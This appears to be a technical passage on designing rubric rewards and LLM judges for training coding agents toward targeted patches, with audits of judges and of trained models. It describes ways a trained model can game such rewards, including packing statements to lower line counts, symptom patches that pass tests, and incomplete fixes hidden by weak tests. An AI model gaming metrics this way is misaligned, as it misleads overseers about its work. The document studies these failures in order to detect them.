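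The revised weights are the most relevant comparison for a team that hopes to solve the problem by reweighting rubric items. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and turned credit for needless medical tests into a small penalty, but appropriateness didn't improve. This was only one set of weights, though, and few of the changes penalized additions.

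The table doesn't show that all-or-nothing groups are necessary. A version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and asking the judge for one score from 1 to 10 after reading the whole checklist worked about as well as ProRubric. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness only to 34.5. These clauses would probably matter more for patches, because a medical answer that buries its main advice often fails other items too, while a padded patch may pass all the others.

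Large groups also make learning harder. If items hold independently, the value of improving one item is

gain = (group weight / total weight) × probability that all the other items in the group hold

If a model meets each of the other three repair items 90% of the time, learning the fourth adds 11/16 × 0.9³ = 0.50 to its expected reward, compared with about 0.006 if it meets each of them only 20% of the time. When the researchers put all items into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards. The reinforcement learning method in all these studies compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so the model can't learn which answer is better when the rewards are identical.

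ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, whose questions call for a broad survey of research (61.1 compared with 62.9). A request for a large feature resembles those questions more than a bug report does, so a team should write its failure clauses to suit each request.

### Weights and negative points

An item's weight limits how much it can add to the total, but its actual contribution also depends on the judge's scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that two items with equal weights can contribute unequally even when the judge ranks answers correctly on both. For example, a judge scoring from 0 to 1 might, on "includes a test", give 0.9 to patches with a test and 0.1 to patches without one. On "makes no unrelated change", it might give 0.6 to clean patches and 0.4 to others. If both items have a weight of 2, including a test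 adds 1.6 points, while avoiding unrelated changes adds only 0.4. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem.

Many teams express absence criteria as negative points instead. There are two common ways to count them. Let P be the total of the positive weights, N the total of the penalties, and let an answer earn a positive points and incur b penalty points:

credit for avoidance = (a + N − b) / (P + N)

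subtraction = (a − b) / P

Mahmoud and colleagues used the first formula for training, and the medical benchmark HealthBench uses the second. With a penalty of 2 points, subtraction gives the targeted patch 11/16 = 0.69 and the rewrite 14/16 = 0.88. The rewrite still scores higher because both formulas rank answers by a − b and differ only in scale. When Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers both ways, the untrained model got 0.212 with subtraction and 0.474 with credit for avoidance. Both sets of scores rose and leveled off together during training.

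Negative points therefore don't solve the problem by themselves. Their practical advantage is that a team may feel free to make a penalty larger than the largest positive weight. The penalty can also grow with the damage if the judge grades how severe the damage is. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which two positive criteria, with weights of 10 and 5 and scores of 4 and 2, earn 50 units. A negative criterion with a weight of −10 and a score of 3 then subtracts 30. For patches, the judge could rate a renamed variable as low severity and a check that rejects valid input as high severity.

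That scoring system leaves negative totals as they are. Raising them to zero would make a patch with one serious unrequested change look the same as a patch with five. Credit for avoidance has a different flaw, because an empty patch earns points for everything it didn't do. In the 18-point version of the example, that adds 2 points to the 5 it gets for leaving existing behavior unchanged, for a score of 7/18. This doesn't change which of two patches ranks higher, but it matters if a team accepts every patch above a fixed score.

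### Gates

A gate is a condition that a patch must meet to score at all. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used gates to train a model on questions about images. They divide criteria into essential and additional ones, score each from 0 to 1, and compute

reward = content gate × format gate × Σ (weight × score)

The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition. Additional criteria can therefore raise an answer's score only if the answer passes the content gate.

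If the three items of weight 3 in the `window_means` rubric were treated as essential, the patch that leaves the workaround but includes all the extras would score 0 instead of 13/16.

Yu and colleagues' full system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than a reward based only on checking the final answer. But the system also extracts and checks answers differently, and they didn't test it without the gate, so the improvement doesn't show how much the gate helped.

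A large enough deduction has the same effect as a gate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, sets the reward to zero if a mandatory requirement fails. For some tasks, its program does this by subtracting 1 for each such failure and raising negative results to 0. The score before deductions never exceeds 1, so a single failure always brings the reward to zero. In the 16-point example, a penalty of more than 5 points reverses the order of the two patches, and a penalty of 16 acts as a gate.

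*One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, points out that a weighted sum preserves a veto only when the weights pass a certain threshold. Sums are still useful, it argues, for choosing among options that already meet the hard requirements. Checking those requirements first suits patches well, since a patch has to work before its scope matters.

A team can also make credit depend on earlier items without setting the whole score to zero. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) arranges criteria in a graph and withholds credit for an item when its prerequisites fail. For example, credit for a new regression test could depend on the fix being correct. This takes more work than a single gate because someone has to specify the dependencies for each request.

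### Why a strict scope gate can backfire

Making the absence criterion a gate too would give the rewrite a score of 0. But scope items are often wrong, and gating on a wrong item produces a wrong label.

Suppose the agent had written the stricter item "The patch changes only `window_means`." The targeted patch fails this item because it also removes the workaround in `report.py`. An incomplete patch that leaves the workaround in place meets the item and earns 8 of the 16 positive points. The table compares five rules, first using the correct item and then the strict one.

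| Effect of failing the scope item | Correct item: targeted / rewrite | Strict item: targeted / incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 2 of 18 points | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
| Loses 6 points by subtraction | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.31 / 0.50 |
| Score is halved | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.50 |
| Score becomes 0 | 0.69 / 0 | 0 / 0.50 |
| Score is halved, after a gate on the three essential items | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0 |

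The targeted patch should win both comparisons. It beats the rewrite only if the subtracted penalty is more than 5 points. When the item is wrong, it beats the incomplete patch only if the penalty is less than 3, so no single penalty works for both comparisons. Under the last rule, the targeted patch wins both because the incomplete patch fails an essential item before scope counts.

The same thing happens on a larger scale with the new required argument that twelve files must supply. A gate that allows changes to only one file scores the complete patch 0 and passes the broken one.

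Such errors are common enough to matter, since even human fixes often lost points on File Change items. If a gate required a fix to pass all four to eight of those items, many good human fixes would score 0.

Gates also magnify the judge's own mistakes. Yu and colleagues' trained judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, with about three criteria per answer. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the items that a patch meets, independently of one another. The chance that a faultless patch scores 0 is

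1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of items in the gate. That is 14% for three items and 34% for eight. In a weighted sum, a mistake on one item of weight 2 would cost the patch only 2 of 18 points.

A team should therefore keep the gate small and, where possible, check it with tests or other programs. In *Bank-World*, when a program checks a requirement directly, a failed check overrides the judge's verdict. For patches, a failing test could override a judge's verdict that the fix is correct, but a passing test shouldn't override a judge's finding of a fault, because the tests may not cover that fault.

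### Keeping scope as a separate score

For preference pairs, a team doesn't need to combine correctness and scope into one number. It can apply the rubric in the same order as the labeling standard:

1. Run the tests and mark the essential items. Drop the pair if either patch fails.
2. Score both patches on the scope items alone.
3. Choose the patch with the higher scope score, and drop the pair if the scores are equal or too close to trust.

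The targeted patch is preferred to the rewrite because both work and only the rewrite fails the scope item. The five points for extras do not count in the comparison. If the agent had written the strict item instead, both patches would fail it, and the team would lose the pair but would not get a wrong label. A scope item can still cause a wrong label when the narrower patch is incomplete in a way that neither the tests nor the essential items cover.

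Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, but a team can still calculate scope separately:

reward = 0 if a test or an essential item fails

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (scope points earned / scope points available) otherwise

A working patch always scores at least 0.5, so breaking the fix to keep the diff small never raises the score. If a rubric has four equally weighted scope items, one wrong verdict lowers the score by 0.125 instead of removing the whole reward. When every patch for a request fails, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The team could give partly correct patches some credit below 0.5, or start with easier requests.

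*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers indirect evidence that a distinct scope item can help. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage didn't fall in either case.

The criterion had an unusually large weight, equal to the original total divided by the number of groups. In a 16-point rubric, that would be between 3.2 and 8 points, compared with a threshold of 5 in the `window_means` example. The result is therefore not evidence that an ordinary item of weight 2 would have the same effect. The new criterion was also very similar to the physicians' criteria used to measure the improvement, which made a gain more likely.

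The judge applied this criterion poorly. A second model reviewed a sample of the judge's "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and considered 52.0% of them unwarranted. Training still improved, probably because the judge failed padded answers more often than clean ones. Adding extra rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate from 54.0% to 81.7%. A noisy item can thus be useful as one part of a reward, but using this one as a gate would have given more than half of the original answers a score of 0.

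## Testing the judge and the trained model

A judge that wrongly fails half of the clean answers on a scope criterion, as in the medical experiment, still returns scores that look normal. A team should therefore test the judge on pairs with known answers before using its labels, and test the coding model after training. A reasonable acceptance procedure has five steps:

1. Audit the judge on padded pairs, showing it each pair in both orders.
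2. Audit it on pairs in which the wider patch is right.
3. Compare its verdicts with human labels on real patches.
4. Train the coding model and compare it with the untrained copy on correctness, unneeded edits, general coding and tasks that need broad changes.
5. Audit the judge again on the trained model's patches before using it for another round.

The team should set the passing scores before it sees any results. It should also keep the audit pairs separate from the examples it uses to adjust the judge's prompt, or the audit will overstate how well the judge does on new patches.

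### Auditing the judge on padded pairs

The narrow patch should win every padded pair. Suppose a team tests a judge on 100 padded pairs, each from a different bug, and the padded patch wins 62. A judge that guessed at random would produce a result at least this far from 50 only about 2% of the time, so the judge is probably biased toward padded patches.

The size of the bias is less certain. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives

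interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.62, n = 100 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval runs from 52% to 71%, so the judge's preference for padding could be slight or strong. If the padded patch won 248 of 400 pairs, the same 62%, the interval would run from 57% to 67%.

These intervals assume independent pairs. If the team instead made five padded versions of each of 20 patches, the judge's verdicts on the same fix would tend to agree. A rough formula for the effective number of pairs is

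effective pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of pairs per bug and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 100 pairs are worth about 33. The interval widens to 45% to 76%, so the audit could no longer rule out guessing.

The passing score should limit the judge's error rate. A score of 50% isn't acceptable, since half of the judge's labels would be wrong. If a team can tolerate wrong labels on 10% of padded pairs, the judge may choose the padded patch in at most 4 of 100 pairs. This is because the confidence interval for 4 errors ends at 9.8%, while the interval for 5 ends at 11.2%.

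### Ties and order-dependent verdicts

The example so far assumes that every pair has a clear winner. Suppose instead that the team shows the judge each of the 100 pairs in both orders. The padded patch wins both times in 44 pairs and the narrow patch wins both times in 20. In the other 36, the judge calls a tie or changes its verdict with the order. The result depends on how the team counts those 36 pairs:

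| Treatment of the 36 unclear pairs | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Give each patch half a win | Padded patch wins 62% | 55%–69% |
| Drop them | Padded patch wins 44 of 64, or 69% | 57%–79% |
| Count them as failures to choose the narrow patch | Judge fails on 80% | 71%–87% |

The first figure estimates the judge's average preference. The second is the share of training labels that would be wrong if the team dropped unclear pairs. The third is the share of pairs that yield no correct label. A team should report the three raw counts (44, 20 and 36) so that nobody can make the judge look better by choosing how to count.

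An audit that shows each pair in only one order can be misleading. If the team always put the padded patch first, a judge that always chose the first patch would seem to prefer padding. If the team tested each pair in both orders, that judge's choice would change with the order, and all 100 pairs would be unclear.

Order effects can also differ between coding tasks. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), changing the position of the correct answer shifted judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Qwen3-32B did better on code generation when the correct answer came first, but better on code repair when it came second. Mittal and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on all pairs with their accuracy on order-consistent pairs. The gap was 8% to 24% for general-purpose judges and 10% to 45% for models fine-tuned as judges. Reward models had no such gap because they score each answer separately.

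Some reversals are random variation. To estimate how many, a team can give the judge each pair twice in the same order, in separate sessions, as Zhao and colleagues did. If 12 verdicts change when the order stays the same and 36 change after a swap, order probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Pairs where the wider patch is right

A judge that always chose the smaller patch would get a perfect score on padded pairs. The next audit therefore uses counterexample pairs, in which the larger patch is better, and the team should report the score on them separately. If a judge is right on 96% of padded pairs and 40% of counterexamples, its 68% average hides the fact that it would teach a model to leave work undone.

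The counterexamples that keep the same two patches but change the request allow a stricter score. The team counts a set as correct only if the judge chooses the narrow patch under the original request and the wider patch under the changed one. A judge that ignores the request and always chooses the same patch gets every set wrong, while random guessing gets about a quarter right.

The audit also needs pairs where the request doesn't explicitly ask for the extra work, and pairs where a small patch hides the symptom while a wider one removes the cause.

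### Comparing the judge with human labels

Pairs that a team builds itself may be easier to judge than real patches. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that Meta used on real patches. Meta's agent wrote patches for failing tests, and the judge filtered them before engineers saw them. It had to reject patches that passed the tests in an unsuitable way, such as by using old libraries or making stylistic changes that engineers disliked. Its prompt included ten acceptable and ten unacceptable patches as examples.

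Engineers labeled 244 of the agent's patches. The reported counts imply these results:

| | Unacceptable to engineers | Acceptable to engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejected | 72 | 11 |
| Judge accepted | 115 | 46 |

The judge rejected 83 patches, of which 72 were unacceptable (a precision of 0.867). These were 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches (a recall of 0.385). It accepted 161 patches, of which 46 were acceptable (a precision of 0.286). These were 46 of the 57 acceptable patches (a recall of 0.807). The paper's table lists the precision and recall figures under the opposite classes, but the counts in its text support the assignment given here.

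Maddila and colleagues emphasize the judge's precision of 0.867, but a judge that rejected patches at random would have had a precision of about 0.77, because engineers rejected 77% of all 244 patches. Filtering reduced the share of unacceptable patches only from 77% to 71%. The judge did better than chance, but if a team used its accepted patches as chosen answers, most of those answers would be patches that engineers didn't want.

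The figures may also overstate the judge's performance. Maddila and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt and say in one place that they used this benchmark to calibrate the judge. If they chose the prompt by its results on the same 244 patches, the judge would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

A team should report precision and recall for both classes, along with the share of patches in each class. It should also measure how often its labelers agree, since a judge can't be expected to match one labeler much better than another person does. In the annotation study by Zhu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on which patch was easier to review for 84.0% of pairs on average.

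### Rechecking the judge when the coding model changes

A judge that passes these audits may fail them later, even if it is unchanged, because its error rate depends on the patches it evaluates. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges read the issue and the patch from each of 35 public submissions and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The submissions all used the same simple agent program, but with different models and settings. Li compared the judges' verdicts with the test results.

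The judges often accepted failing patches, and the rate varied enormously between submissions:

| Judge | Median share of failing patches accepted | Range across submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5%–95.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5%–90.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0%–69.0% |

On the same issues, the judges accepted failing patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failing patches from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight submissions built on OpenHands, a different agent program.

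A judge can therefore show progress that the tests don't confirm. Li used each of the three judges to compare 20 pairs of older and newer versions. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's results showed a significant improvement but the test results were inconclusive. When one submission based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a higher-effort setup, the share of issues resolved fell by 0.4 points when measured by the tests, but rose by 8.0 points when judged by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 points when judged by GPT-6 Sol.

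It is tempting to correct the judge's scores with error rates measured on the older model. The standard correction is

estimated success rate = (share accepted − F) / (T − F)

where T is the share of working patches that the judge accepts and F is the share of failing patches that it accepts. Suppose that for the old model, T is 0.9, F is 0.6 and the true success rate is 55%. The judge accepts 76.5% of its patches. The new model truly succeeds 60% of the time, but its failures are more convincing, so F rises to 0.7 and the judge accepts 82%. The uncorrected difference is 5.5 points, close to the true 5. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate for the new model is (0.82 − 0.60)/0.30 = 73%, an apparent gain of 18 points.

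The correction fails because it divides the change in the judge's errors by T − F, which is small for a weak judge. In Li's data, the correction raised the average error of the 60 comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of them worse.

A judge can also react to a habit unrelated to success. In a separate test on retail customer-service conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but which didn't affect the benchmark's reward. GPT-6 Sol cited that rule in 31.7% of its explanations for rejecting successful Claude conversations.

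Li's judges assessed correctness, so the study doesn't show how a scope judge's error would change. But preference training deliberately changes the unneeded edits a model makes. A judge that could spot 60 lines of input checks may miss one small change to a return value. Rerunning the judge on the old audit pairs wouldn't reveal this, because they contain only the old kinds of patch. The team should draw new patches from the trained model and have people label them.

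Li's results also suggest relying on the labels when comparing two models. Li recommends choosing at least about 40 tasks at random and getting the true result for both models on each. With 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between the models was 14.9 points wide. Adding the judge's verdicts on all the other tasks narrowed it only to 14.2 points.

The test results that Li treated as ground truth contain errors. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of failing patches that most judges had accepted, it disagreed with the test result for 23.4% of them. These disagreements weren't more common for stronger agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern, but no person has checked them. Repeat verdicts on 100 patches agreed only 86% to 91% of the time.

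### Testing the trained model

The trained model and its untrained copy should attempt the same held-out tasks, including kinds of bug that the training pairs didn't contain. A paired comparison counts the tasks on which the two models differ. Suppose that out of 400 tasks, the trained model fails 30 that the original solved and solves 18 that the original failed. Its solve rate changes by −12/400, or −3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −6.4 to +0.4. This drop isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the trained model is as correct as the original. If the team can accept a loss of at most 2 points, this model hasn't passed, because the whole interval should lie above −2.

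If the trained model solves only the easier tasks, its average patch may be smaller for that reason alone, so the team should compare unneeded edits on the tasks that both models solve and report the success rate beside them. The team should also separately count files that the agent creates for itself. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), 206 of 282 patches from one setup with Qwen3.5 still contained such files, mostly test and debugging scripts, because the runs had used up their budget before the agent could clean up.

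Real bugs are a harder test than planted ones. Zhu and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning models on Java bugs from Defects4J whose fixes stay within one method, although they had trained the models only on planted Python bugs:

| Model | Bugs repaired | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4B, trained | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14B, untrained | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
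| 14B, trained | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The models also made smaller edits in another language, with little change in the success rate. But they repaired so few bugs that the test provides little evidence about harder repairs.

The team should next run a general coding benchmark, since DPO lowered the LiveCodeBench score in the same study. The last group of tasks should require broad changes, such as moving duplicated code into one function, renaming a public method everywhere or adding a feature across several files. Zhu and colleagues' tests exclude this kind of work, so their results can't show whether training for small edits harms it. The team should score these tasks by whether the model made every required change, and shouldn't give credit for a small patch.

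### Signs that a model edits too little or hides its edits

Training against large patches can produce several failures that an average patch size won't reveal:

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom patch | The patch ignores an exception, forces a bad result into range or handles only the reported input | Run related inputs that the request doesn't mention |
| Missing call sites | Other code that needs the same change stays as it was | Search for every use of the changed code and test each one |
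| Omitted tests | Fewer patches include a regression test than before training | Compare both models on projects that require tests |
| Packed statements | The number of changed lines falls but the number of changed tokens doesn't | Reprint both versions with one statement per line |
| Refusal to refactor | The model makes a token edit or argues for leaving the code alone | Ask explicitly for a broad change and check that it is complete |

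*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes instructions that forbid the three kinds of symptom patch in the table. The workaround in `report.py` from the earlier example is a fourth kind of symptom patch, because it leaves the loop broken.

Symptom patches aren't always small. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks with simple reference fixes that no agent had solved. The agents found the right file every time, but in 10 tasks they repaired a symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. In one Matplotlib bug, a figure's resolution doubled when a user reloaded it from a saved file. The developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure, while the agent edited four files that handle display. A team that looks for symptom patches only among the smallest patches would miss this one.

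Patches often miss call sites when a bug spans several places. For a bug in Astropy, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that three of four agents made the same incomplete fix. They handled the new type of input where it entered the library, but not in the internal comparisons that used it later. *OmniCode* (2026) lists similar signs of an incomplete fix, such as repairing JSON output but not XML.

The damage from a patch may appear only when someone makes a later change. In a case from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), developers made some old Python names work throughout a module, while an agent rewrote only the uses inside one function. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. In later work on the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed because other code still used the undefined names. *ChainSWE* (2026) describes a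 fix that needed changes in four files, but the agent changed only two. The agent's next repair was correct, but a test still failed because of the earlier omission. A team can look for such failures by giving the model several related requests in a row and keeping its earlier patches in place.

Omitted tests are easy to overlook because a patch without tests looks more targeted. The checklist in *PROBE* (2026) has questions about whether a fix adds a test, rewrites what an existing test checks, or leaves equivalent call sites untouched. Each answer must cite the output of a command, which makes a careless answer easier to catch. People reviewing a sample of the trained model's patches could use similar questions.

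Packing statements together is a way to lower a line count without editing less. The needless type check for `window_means` normally takes two lines, but a model could write it as one:

```python
if not isinstance(values, list): raise TypeError("values must be a list")
```

Packed onto fewer lines, the check still has 14 tokens and does the same thing. If a reward or a rubric item counts lines, a model could learn to pack code like this, which makes it harder to read. Comparing several measures would expose the packing. Zhu and colleagues checked their results with a line count and with a comparison of syntax trees, which represent the code's structure and largely ignore its layout. Both ranked the four training methods in the same order as excess edit distance did, so packing probably doesn't explain the smaller patches in that experiment.

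### Why weak tests hide both errors

A test suite can miss an unneeded edit or an incomplete patch when no test runs the code that the model needlessly changed or failed to change. The success rate stays high in both cases, and the incomplete patch also scores better on patch size.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, examined this problem in EDIT-Bench, a benchmark of 108 editing requests that developers had made in their own editors. They could measure test coverage, the share of code that the tests run, for 91 of them. In 39 of these, the tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines. About 23 of those 39 test suites (59%) would not detect changes outside the requested edit.

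One request was to add dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests only counted the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, also change the size of the network's convolution filters, and still pass. The tests for another problem checked for a `fill` setting that the original code already had, so they never tested the new coloring logic the developer wanted.

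The 59% is an estimate, because Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label what each suite covered and checked only some of the labels by hand. It also applies only to the low-coverage suites. Even a high-coverage suite can miss wrong code, since a test can run a line without checking its result. Tests can also reject correct code. Every model failed the same 15 problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur traced 11 of these to faults in the benchmark, such as a test that expected 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5.

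They recommend tests that check whether the requested edit works and whether existing behavior survives. A team can test its own suite by making two faulty versions of a correct patch, one with an unrequested change in behavior and one with a required edit missing. The suite should pass the correct patch and fail both faulty ones. For `window_means`, a suite that uses only lists would miss the added type check, and a suite that never runs the report would miss the workaround left in `report.py`. Adding a test that passes a tuple and another that checks the finished report would catch both.
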